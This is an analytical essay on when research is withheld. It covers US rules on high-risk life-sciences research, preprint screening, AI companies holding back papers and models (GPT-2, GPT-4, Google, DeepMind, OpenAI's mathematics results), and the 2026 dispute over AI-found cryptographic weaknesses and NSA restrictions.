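The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". To meet this definition, the work must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful or easier to spread. It must also be capable of causing serious harm to society, for example by overwhelming hospitals or damaging agriculture.

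Earlier rules covered 15 named pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. Speakers told the National Academies that these rules covered some harmless work and missed some dangerous work. The new definition can cover a danger that nobody thought to list, but it's less predictable, because two reviewers could easily disagree about whether an experiment "could" do serious harm.

Research that might meet the definition needs a review before an agency can fund it. The scientist and a committee at their institution first write an assessment of the risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks. A single national body then aims to make a recommendation within 90 days. The government calls this body independent, although the funding agencies set it up and officials sit on it. The body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report on its recommendations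 every year.

The policy also partly remedies the weakness in the journals' statistics. Scientists who apply for funding must state in writing whether their work meets the definition, and the national body may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year to look for dangerous projects that nobody flagged. A low number of flagged projects would mean much more if these audits also found few mistakes. Scientists who deliberately give a false answer can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

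Journals receive only suggestions, such as that editors "could consider" a stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous work. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. The plan for reducing a project's risks may include telling publishers about the work before submitting a paper. That would at least give an editor time to find a qualified reviewer. The editors of the flu papers had to do this after the research was complete.

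The policy has two large gaps. First, it does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. The rules do apply if a scientist plans to make such a design in a laboratory. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI's role in biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that the government had not banned the use of AI in hazardous projects. Second, an institution that takes no federal money for life sciences is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, so an AI company could study biological design with its own funds and face no review under the policy.

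The policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees. The 2025 order still suspends federally funded research that might be dangerous until an agency's guidance and the new reviews are in place.

### Machine-learning conferences and the preprint problem

Machine learning researchers publish much of their peer-reviewed work at conferences, and NeurIPS and ICML are two of the largest. NeurIPS asks authors to complete a checklist that includes possible harms and the safeguards on any data or model with a high risk of misuse. If a reviewer flags a paper, ethics specialists can examine it and may suggest that the authors discuss a danger more fully, restrict access to a dataset or add safeguards to a model. The specialists advise the conference organizers, who make the final decision and can reject the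 paper.

ICML asks for a statement about a paper's impact on society, but authors who see nothing that needs special mention can use a standard sentence saying so. Its reviewers can also flag ethical concerns. At both conferences these concerns include privacy, consent and discrimination, so reviewers have many subjects to consider besides misuse. Neither conference has a specific threshold for harm like the one in Anthropic's policy on models. Their reviews help improve papers, but they weren't designed to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading.

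They would struggle to do so anyway, because both conferences let authors post a paper online before reviewers have seen it. Biology has the same problem with preprint servers, which make papers public before any outside reviewer reads them. Inder Verma, then editor of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, asked the National Academies what could be done about such papers. *Preprinting Microbiology* (2017) urged the servers to screen papers the way traditional journals do. After publishers and editors met in September 2025, WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* still listed alternative routes to publication as a weakness.

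Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, estimated how much sensitive material appears on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers posted there in 2024 and 2025 for words linked to dangerous research, and found 2,361 matches. A language model then scored the most recent 1,000 of these on 17 criteria and flagged 232 on at least one.

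If those 1,000 were typical of the 2,361, the method would flag about 550 papers, or 1% of the total. A specialist could look at each one, since that is only about five a week. But a flag often means only that the subject is sensitive. One flagged paper was about how bat coronaviruses might spread to other species, which public health agencies have good reason to study. The researchers did not give the model full texts or check its judgements against those of experts on a large scale, and its scores on repeated runs fell short of the usual standard of reliability on every criterion. Journals could use software like this to choose papers for a person to read, but its flags would be a poor basis for rejecting them.

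Sharma and colleagues suggested that authors declare sensitive work when they post a preprint, and that journals keep abstracts open while limiting detailed methods to verified researchers. The declaration would work best if authors made it before the paper went online. An AI company can avoid even this check by publishing on its own website, where no outside editor has to see the paper first.

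## What have AI companies held back, and on what grounds?

When an AI company finds its own research inconvenient, its managers can delay the paper, ask for changes or stop the study early. Outsiders usually learn of this only if the company announces it or an employee talks to a reporter, often anonymously.

### GPT-2: a hold with a review date

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in a plausible style. It published a paper and a small version of the model, with 124 million parameters, or weights. It withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion, along with the training code and data. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, the company said it did so because people might misuse the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss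 it publicly again in six months.

The company then released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile it watched online forums for signs of misuse and gave outside researchers early access to study particular risks. Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found the model's news stories. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version, so releasing it seemed to add little danger from fabricated news. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make the model produce extremist propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognized about 95% of the full model's text, but thought that rate too low to rely on the detector alone.

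*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, by OpenAI and its partners, reports that the monitoring found people discussing misuse but no strong evidence of anyone carrying it out. The people discussing it seemed to have little technical skill. This is only weak evidence that the full model was harmless, because a competent attacker has no reason to explain his plans on a public forum, and for most of that period he could not have obtained the full model.

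There is better evidence that withholding the full model was becoming less useful. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month, two researchers from Brown University released their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. OpenAI withheld the full model for almost nine months, and for more than two of those months anyone could download a close substitute.

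OpenAI handled its decision to withhold the model well. It gave one main reason, set a time to review the decision, and published enough evidence for critics to dispute its reasoning. Some researchers complained that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention, and that suspicion is hard to dismiss because calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises it.

### GPT-4: two grounds in one sentence

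By March 2023, OpenAI was selling access to its models and had well-funded competitors. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* described how the new model performed on exams and other tests, but omitted the model's size, design, hardware, training data, training method and the amount of computing used. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons.

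OpenAI didn't say which ground applied to which omission. Publishing the training method might have helped a careless developer build a powerful model sooner, which relates to the worry about a race that OpenAI expressed in its Charter. The number of parameters seems less likely to help someone planning a fraud. Some outsiders suspected that OpenAI also withheld the data because a list of sources would help copyright holders sue, but OpenAI did not give that reason in the report.

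Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was a less important reason than competition for withholding information, though he expected that to change. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in the past. Readers could not have worked out this ranking from the technical report, and senior insiders rarely give one on the record.

OpenAI did publish many of its safety findings in a separate document, including examples of harmful answers the model gave during testing. It also said it planned to share more technical details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. But it did not name these advisers or set a date for publishing more.

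OpenAI had promised on its early mission page not to keep information private for private benefit, and withholding information to protect a product from rivals seems to break that promise. OpenAI could reply that its revenue pays for safety research, but that argument, like the one about a race, would justify withholding anything a competitor might want.

### Google's review of "sensitive topics"

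In 2020 Google, which already checked its scientists' papers for trade secrets, added a review of "sensitive topics", according to a Reuters investigation carried by Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). On internal webpages, Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on certain subjects, including bias in Google's own services, the oil industry, China, religion and self-driving vehicles. According to one page, projects that looked harmless could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Except possibly for the ethical issues, these were risks to Google, not risks that readers would misuse the research.

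Reuters found three papers whose authors had changed them after company reviewers asked:

- A paper on systems that recommend content had named YouTube, which Google owns, and warned that such systems could spread disinformation and cause political polarization. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". They removed every reference to Google products, and the published version said the systems could promote accurate information.
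- A paper on understanding foreign languages softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate. This account rests on one unnamed source.
- A paper on how language models can reveal personal data and copyrighted text had discussed possible breaches of copyright and European privacy law. The authors removed the legal discussion after exchanging more than 100 emails with reviewers, and Google published the rest. A person familiar with the matter, whom Reuters did not name, described the deleted passage.

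The evidence is strongest for the recommendation paper because Reuters saw a draft and could compare it with the published text. Reporters also heard the message in which the manager made the request about tone. The manager added that the authors shouldn't hide from "the real challenges", so the request was not an order to suppress the findings. But the published paper gave a more favourable account than the draft.

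The paper on revealing personal data complicates the case against releasing models. Its researchers extracted the text from GPT-2, which they could study closely because OpenAI had published it. Publishing the model made the personal data in it easier to extract, but also let outsiders discover the problem.

Four Google researchers told Reuters they thought the company was starting to interfere with important studies of technological harms. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said on the record that blocking papers for reasons unrelated to good peer review would be censorship. Google declined to comment on the investigation. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, had already said that the company supported research on AI ethics and was trying to improve its reviews. He said its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. That count would include any papers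 that reviewers had softened, so it doesn't show whether the company interfered with the research.

Timnit Gebru, who led Google's AI ethics team with Mitchell, had left that month in a dispute over another paper. She said Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish research on the harms of language models. Google said it had accepted her resignation. Dean criticized the paper for dwelling on possible harms without discussing efforts to reduce them. A reviewer could reasonably make that complaint about quality, but authors can usually fix such an omission by adding a few paragraphs. Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review. The paper came out at an academic conference in March 2021. By then Google had dismissed Mitchell, saying she had broken its security rules.

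### DeepMind's six-month embargo

Seven unnamed current and former research scientists told the Financial Times that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, has since made publication harder. They described stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Two people familiar with the process said researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduced part of the newspaper's report.

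Three of the former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to release papers that competitors could exploit and papers that made Google's Gemini models look worse than rival models. One current researcher could not imagine the company now publishing its 2017 work on the transformer, the design that most language models still use.

The six-month embargo is easier to defend than the rest of the process. It is long enough for a company to turn an idea into a product, and the paper still reaches other scientists. But the need for a head start does much less to explain the reluctance to publish papers that make Gemini look bad, because a head start on a new method eventually runs out, while a company may never have a good time to publish an unfavourable comparison.

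Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a Norwegian AI company, doubted that DeepMind would still release projects as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, as readily as before (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). She may be right, but the embargo that the scientists described applied to strategic papers on generative AI, so it is not direct evidence about a scientific tool like AlphaFold.

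The Financial Times also reported an unnamed DeepMind employee's claim that the company had blocked a paper revealing vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT, because publishing it might have looked like retaliation. Another unnamed person, described as close to DeepMind, said the company didn't block papers on security flaws and routinely published them after giving the affected company a chance to fix the flaws. DeepMind said its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. Outsiders can't tell from two anonymous accounts which is right. It would help to know whether DeepMind told OpenAI about the flaws, and whether it let the authors publish once OpenAI had fixed them.

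### OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Four people made the claim anonymously, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. They said this reluctance had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team, including Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, Cunningham described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED learned of the message from its sources, and Cunningham declined to comment.

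OpenAI denied suppressing research. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), OpenAI spokesperson Rob Friedlander said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. He said the team's work included identifying "where societal impacts or disruptions may arise". Both sides could be telling the truth, since a team can grow and publish more papers while managers hold back its least welcome findings. Testing the complaint would require a list of everything the team had finished, published or not.

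In an internal message, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the company should discuss hard subjects, but that it also had to take responsibility for outcomes because it was putting AI into the world. He wanted it to build solutions as well as raise problems. That is a sensible aim for a company, but a poor condition for publishing a study of job losses, because governments may be better placed than OpenAI to respond to unemployment and can start sooner if they see the evidence.

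Two other facts make the complaint more plausible but don't prove it. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, whose job includes protecting the company's political interests. And when Miles Brundage, formerly the company's head of policy research, left in October 2024, he said publicly that it had become hard to publish on every topic that mattered to him, because OpenAI was so prominent that people reviewed its publications from many angles. His account suggests that OpenAI was cautious about publishing, but not necessarily that it hid bad news.

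The claims became more specific in 2026, when Jasmine Sun reported in the New York Times that Lehane had stopped or sidelined several studies. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, a newsletter essay on her report, listed five subjects:

- AI's effects on the environment
- the gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT
- the gap between urban and rural use
- how ChatGPT influences users' career decisions
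- long-run economic forecasts

Sun's sources for these claims were anonymous. They also said the company had a rule against releasing anything about a problem until it had a solution. Lehane, speaking on the record, said OpenAI wanted to do "applied physics, not theoretical physics". Saunders pointed out that Lehane didn't deny giving some kinds of research a lower priority. Friedlander's denial was a response to the earlier claims in WIRED, not to those made by Sun's sources.

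The alleged rule sounds like the practice of keeping a software flaw private until there is a patch. Unlike a software flaw, though, the finding that rural people use ChatGPT less can't be used to attack anyone. Some of the subjects also have no complete solution, so a researcher could wait for one indefinitely.

It is unclear how many of these studies were finished. Saunders thought the reporting suggested that OpenAI had made economic forecasts and kept them private, but conceded that long-run forecasts about such a new technology might be premature. Whether a study was finished matters because a promise to publish covers only finished research. A manager who stops an unwelcome study halfway through does not break that promise, even if the reason was to avoid publishing the result.

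Anthropic has published some findings that reflect badly on its product. Saunders mentioned a study of users who regretted following its model's personal advice, and another in which junior engineers who used AI understood their work less well. He also said that publishing bad results is part of Anthropic's brand. These papers show that an AI company can publish some unwelcome findings without seriously harming itself, but they don't show that Anthropic publishes all of its own.

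### The mathematics results of 2026

The mathematics dispute began with announcements that contained too little information. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science and said that each had cost less than $2,000 in computing. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving. Without that number, readers couldn't tell whether the model usually succeeded or OpenAI had picked a few successes from many failures.

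On September 21, OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a newer internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It did not release the solutions. It said it was still discussing how best to inform mathematicians, whose field was changing faster than its own mathematicians had expected. A mathematician working on a long-standing open problem could not tell whether OpenAI had already solved it.

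Nine mathematicians announced an independent advisory group, AGMAI, on the same day. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external board, and they decided to form their own group and invite others. AGMAI said in *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that members took no payment and had no power over any company's decisions. Hairer added in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that they had signed nothing limiting their public statements, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. This left the group free to criticize OpenAI publicly if the company ignored its advice.

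AGMAI surveyed mathematicians and received over 600 replies. Eight days after the announcement, it published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, a set of recommendations that it said a clear plurality of respondents supported. The main recommendation was to release significant results as soon as possible. People who answer such a survey probably have stronger opinions than those who don't, so the replies are a useful guide to the objections but may not represent all mathematicians.

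On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of results. The table compares the release with what AGMAI had requested, using OpenAI's account and the analysis in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

| AGMAI asked for | OpenAI's release on October 6 |
|---|---|
| The prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results |
| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Summaries for the same ten |
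| The time taken and estimated cost | An estimate of computing, averaging about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use per result |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 problems attempted |
| Computer-checkable proofs as far as possible | Complete versions for 42% of the results |
| A repository that no AI lab controls | OpenAI's own public repository, while it looked for alternatives |
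| An end to testing advanced problems on private models | No; OpenAI continued |

The results looked less impressive once the number of attempts was known. OpenAI published something on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%, while an earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45%. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI counted only 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 234, which is 6% of the problems attempted. That is still a great deal of new mathematics. Publishing the number of attempts let mathematicians judge how often the model succeeded, and it revealed nothing dangerous.

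OpenAI published mathematical results but withheld the model that produced them, and it could have different reasons for each decision. It said it had to keep testing its private models on mathematics and science to develop better tools for those fields, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) quotes AGMAI's fear of a "two-tier system" in which AI labs outrun everyone else. OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly.

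Some mathematicians thought the release itself was a mistake. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM 2026) called it "a demonstration of power" rather than scholarship and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It objected that nobody had asked for the work and that OpenAI had ignored AGMAI's request to stop private testing. It also complained about the scale of the release, with some reason, because specialists may be unable to check hundreds of papers at once. But delaying all the papers until people understood them would have left OpenAI with even more knowledge that nobody else had.

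OpenAI had good reason to check the papers before release. Within four days of releasing them, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for advanced mathematics. OpenAI had warned that results without computer-checkable proofs might contain problems, and it kept earlier versions public so readers could see what had changed. A company that gives such a warning can often publish its results and correct them later.

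Later that month, OpenAI let outside experts advise on how to release three further discoveries. AGMAI soon objected to a delay, probably in releasing the Yang–Mills physics results. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) posted on October 27, the group noted that OpenAI had said it was waiting for a computer-checkable proof. OpenAI had since said that the proof was complete, so AGMAI saw "no scientific reason" to wait longer. The delay was unusually easy to challenge because OpenAI's stated reason for it would no longer apply after a recognizable event, the completion of the proof.

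The physicists reviewing the Yang–Mills work still had a reason of their own for holding it until November 25. Douglas and colleagues found that the formal theorem OpenAI had chosen as its test did not at first go quite far enough to prove the announced result. They formulated stronger tests, which the work passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier research. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but someone still has to check that it proves what the announcement claims. When the physicists released the remaining material, they marked it as unassessed and listed the problems they knew about, as OpenAI could have done in October.

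### Why mixed grounds are the hardest to check

The table sorts the cases by the reason given and by who gave it. Some cases appear more than once because the company and its employees gave different reasons, or because the company gave several.

| Ground | Stated publicly by the company | Known from insiders or internal documents |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | GPT-2; GPT-4 (as "safety") | None |
| Competition | GPT-4 | DeepMind's reluctance to help rivals (anonymous) |
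| Reputation | None | Google's recommendation paper; its translation paper (anonymous); DeepMind's papers unflattering to Gemini and its ChatGPT paper (anonymous, the latter disputed); OpenAI's economic research (mostly anonymous, denied) |
| Law | None | Google's paper on personal data (anonymous) |
| Quality | Gebru's paper at Google; OpenAI's 2026 mathematics | None |

Companies in the table publicly cited misuse and quality as reasons for withholding research, and once competition, but never reputation. One would expect this if they preferred to give respectable reasons, though the sample is small and far from random. Reporters hear about disputes because someone is angry, so the table can't show how often companies withhold research for any of these reasons.

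When a company gives a single reason for withholding research, outsiders can test it. If the reason is misuse, they can ask whether attackers already have the information and whether the company has warned the people who could defend against it. If the reason is quality, they can ask what the reviewers still need to check. If the reason is competition, the company should stop withholding the research once it has used its head start.

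When a company gives several grounds for withholding research, disproving one doesn't change the outcome, because the company can rely on another. Suppose a lab withholds a training method for reasons of safety and competition, and another lab then publishes the same method. Attackers can now read it elsewhere, so withholding it no longer protects anyone. The first lab can still refuse to publish its own version because the details might help a rival. If a critic objects that protecting profits is a poor reason for secrecy, the lab can cite safety again. It doesn't have to lie to do this, since both reasons may have been real when it made the decision.

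Readers can better judge a safety exception if they know whether danger alone would have been enough reason to withhold each item. OpenAI could have told them this for GPT-4 by giving separate reasons for withholding the model's size, data and training method. Readers would then have known which omissions were due to competition, and which ones OpenAI should reconsider if the danger passed.

A lab that withholds a paper for an honest reason can later find other reasons to keep it private. A paper on a rival's security flaws may be dangerous to publish until the rival fixes them. After that, publishing it may only start a quarrel or prompt the rival to look for flaws in the lab's own systems. If the lab recorded only that the paper was "sensitive", a later reviewer could keep it private without noticing that the original reason no longer applied.

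## What do disputes over withheld cryptography show?

A lab that finds a weakness in widely used encryption has a better reason for secrecy than one whose paper might embarrass it, because someone who exploits the weakness may be able to read private messages or impersonate a bank. But governments also want to read other people's messages, so officials who ask researchers to keep a weakness quiet may want to exploit it themselves. The US National Security Agency (NSA) both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and it has argued with researchers over publication since the 1970s.

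### The voluntary review of 1981

In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. The NSA acknowledged that they had not used classified material, but an internal history shows that the agency regarded the technique as classified anyway.

In July 1977, an NSA employee wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers, to warn that such publications might break export law. According to the National Academies report of 1982, the institute still held a planned symposium, but faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that universities would defend the work legally. The government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's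 finding that the employee had acted on his own initiative.

In 1978, the government ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret after his university applied for a patent on it. The government withdrew the order within months, after public protests. NSA tried to fund mathematics proposals that researchers had sent to the National Science Foundation, according to Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*. Academics worried that NSA would want control over publication in return for its money.

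Inman asked for talks, and in 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Most of its members represented academic societies, and one was NSA's general counsel. NSA had suggested a law that would make review compulsory. In February 1981, the group instead recommended trying a voluntary system:

1. NSA would tell researchers what kinds of cryptography papers it wanted to see.
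2. Authors could send it their manuscripts before publication.
3. NSA would reply promptly with any changes it wanted, and explain them as far as security allowed.
4. An author who disagreed could ask a five-member committee for advice. NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from names put forward by the council.
5. The author and publisher would make the final decision.

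The last step was the most important safeguard because it left the decision to people who wanted to publish. The committee's members would have security clearances, so authors also had a way to test NSA's reasons without revealing the secret.

Davida was the group's only dissenter. He thought that even voluntary restraints would discourage good research and could lead to compulsory ones. He also argued that businesses and the public needed strong encryption, and that the NSA should protect the country by staying ahead of other researchers rather than slowing them down.

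NSA seems to have challenged few of the papers it received, but this is weak evidence that it was restrained, because authors who expected an objection could choose not to submit their work. Journals' low refusal rates are weak evidence that dangerous papers are rare for the same reason.

A company could find it harder than a professor to refuse NSA's requests. In 1989, Xerox sent NSA a paper in which Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher, described new encryption methods. NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. A reviewer then gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it to an internet discussion group. Merkle presented the work at a conference the following year.

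The voluntary system gradually lost importance. It did not bind researchers abroad, and as the field grew, NSA would have had to persuade more and more authors, any of whom could ignore it. The internet then made it easy to publish without a journal. In late 2026, by contrast, the government could get much of the most advanced AI work paused by asking three companies.

### Bernstein and the publication of encryption code

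The government could also use export controls, which limited the sharing of technical data. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials had applied these limits to academic research, even at open scientific meetings in the United States.

In 1992, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. The department said he did, because export rules treated the program as a munition. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled in his favour.

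In May 1999, two of the three judges on an appeals panel agreed that Daniel Bernstein's source code was a form of speech and that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained it. They found that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that some applications could wait indefinitely, and that applicants could not ask a court to review a refusal. Any lab's internal review could also give reviewers almost unlimited discretion or leave papers waiting indefinitely.

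The ruling did not become a lasting precedent. The appeals court withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. Bernstein challenged the remaining rules, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce them against him.

The government would probably have a stronger argument for stopping someone from publishing a working attack than it had against Bernstein, who had written code to protect messages. A researcher can challenge a licensing rule in court, but if a company agrees to a private request from NSA, there is no refusal for a judge to review.

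### What happened in late 2026

OpenAI's release of more than 300 mathematical results in October 2026 worried some of the world's leading cryptographers, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*. By late November, rumours had spread that AI companies could break widely used encryption.

Anthropic was willing to publish some results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several of the new post-quantum standards. It gave them privately to several outside cryptographers on November 16 and published them on November 30. The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a body of outside experts formed that month, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack fell far short of compromising the current standards.

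Also on November 30, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had recently told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography.

On December 2, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. Officials also said there was no immediate threat, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, supported the move to the new standards.

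Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, then confirmed that there had been a discovery. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). This confirmation from outside the companies was useful, but it came from another government agency and included no evidence that cryptographers could examine.

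On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement. The table sets out what they disclosed and what they left out.

| Subject | Disclosed | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| The weaknesses | They lie in the underlying mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet, and have always existed | Which algorithms they affect, and how badly |
| The discovery | Each company's researchers found weaknesses separately "in recent months" while testing unreleased models | The methods and exact dates, and whether both companies found the same weaknesses |
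| The danger | There is no immediate threat to the public, and the US post-quantum standards are unaffected | The evidence for this assessment |
| The government's role | The companies reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials on what to disclose and when | Who has the final say |
| The next steps | Both companies will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, restrict access to the findings and strengthen safeguards on their models | When they will publish the findings or review the decision |

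The companies also said that the findings were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. Saying so was important because readers who confused the two might have delayed moving to the new standards.

The most serious omission for defenders is how bad the weaknesses are. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reported that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the findings break the affected algorithms completely or only weaken some of the assumptions behind them. Johnson also described how speculation grew increasingly dire without this information. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported, without naming his sources, that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

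The companies also withheld the dates of their discoveries, perhaps partly because the dates would help a foreign government work out which generation of AI models it needs to make similar discoveries. But without the dates, outsiders can't estimate how long the secret is likely to last. If both companies found the same weakness, the time between their discoveries would be some of the best evidence of how soon a third lab might find it.

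### The restrictions NSA is reportedly considering

On December 6, Reuters reported that NSA was considering much broader controls on cryptography research that uses AI. Its two sources were anonymous. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carried the report, the proposals would:

- require people in the AI industry to have US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work
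- give NSA a first look at any significant findings about breaking codes
- limit the ability of commercial AI users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The NSA did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

The sources also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused this research at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic paused in October, and both said Google's work had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei agreed that the administration had asked for a pause but thought it was unclear whether every company had complied.

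Security clearances could change who controls the results. A company's independent discovery usually falls outside the executive order on classification, but people who accept clearances often also agree to submit their writing for government review. Many of the companies' cryptographers are not American, and one of Reuters' sources said that some feared the government would classify their work and forbid them to see it.

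OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast that government officials were right to decide "who sees what when" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*). An elected government has a better claim than a company to make national security decisions. But the NSA could use an undisclosed weakness to gather intelligence, so it may benefit from secrecy.

NSA's warning on December 2 is evidence that it was not simply trying to keep these weaknesses for its own use, because every organization that moves to the new standards makes the old weaknesses less useful to spies. If NSA saw later findings first, however, it could decide whether to warn anyone before the public knew about them.

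The companies also have a reason to cooperate that the academics of 1981 lacked. VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models after examining them. A company that needs officials' approval for its next product may find it hard to refuse their request about a paper, even when compliance is voluntary.

### Disclosure, delay and the pause on research

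The security expert Bruce Schneier argued for disclosure. He thought other researchers could soon reproduce the findings with AI systems that lack the companies' restrictions, and that some might already have done so. Nick Sullivan, a cryptographer who has worked at Apple and Cloudflare, also saw signs that others could reproduce the findings, but thought temporary secrecy could give defenders time and reduce the harm. 凤凰网科技 relayed both views from the Wall Street Journal.

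Schneier and Sullivan seem to disagree more about whether a short delay is worthwhile than about whether the secret will last. Sullivan has the better case for withholding the attack method now. Defenders already have replacement algorithms and can install them without knowing how the attack works, whereas someone must understand a new software flaw before writing a patch for it.

But Schneier's argument is stronger for the other omissions. An organization with thousands of systems needs to know which to replace first. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing but could not share all the details. According to Tsai, he advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two widely used families of encryption. This advice is safe, but a hospital following it may have to treat nearly every system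 as urgent, while a company with a fuller briefing might know where to start.

Delay also becomes less useful with time. If the median time to rediscovery were 12 months, the secret would have only a one-in-eight chance of lasting three years, and many organizations could take that long to replace their encryption. Estimates of how far Chinese AI developers lag behind American ones suggest a period shorter than three years. One of Reuters' sources mentioned 90 days, while Mowshowitz thought Chinese developers would take about 12 months to make similar discoveries.

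One argument for a longer hold is that new encryption does not protect messages someone has already copied, so publishing an attack could expose them even after every system has changed. NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of decrypting it later. But a lab could use this argument to withhold the method for decades, so it should have to show that publication would help people who hold copied messages and could not find the attack themselves.

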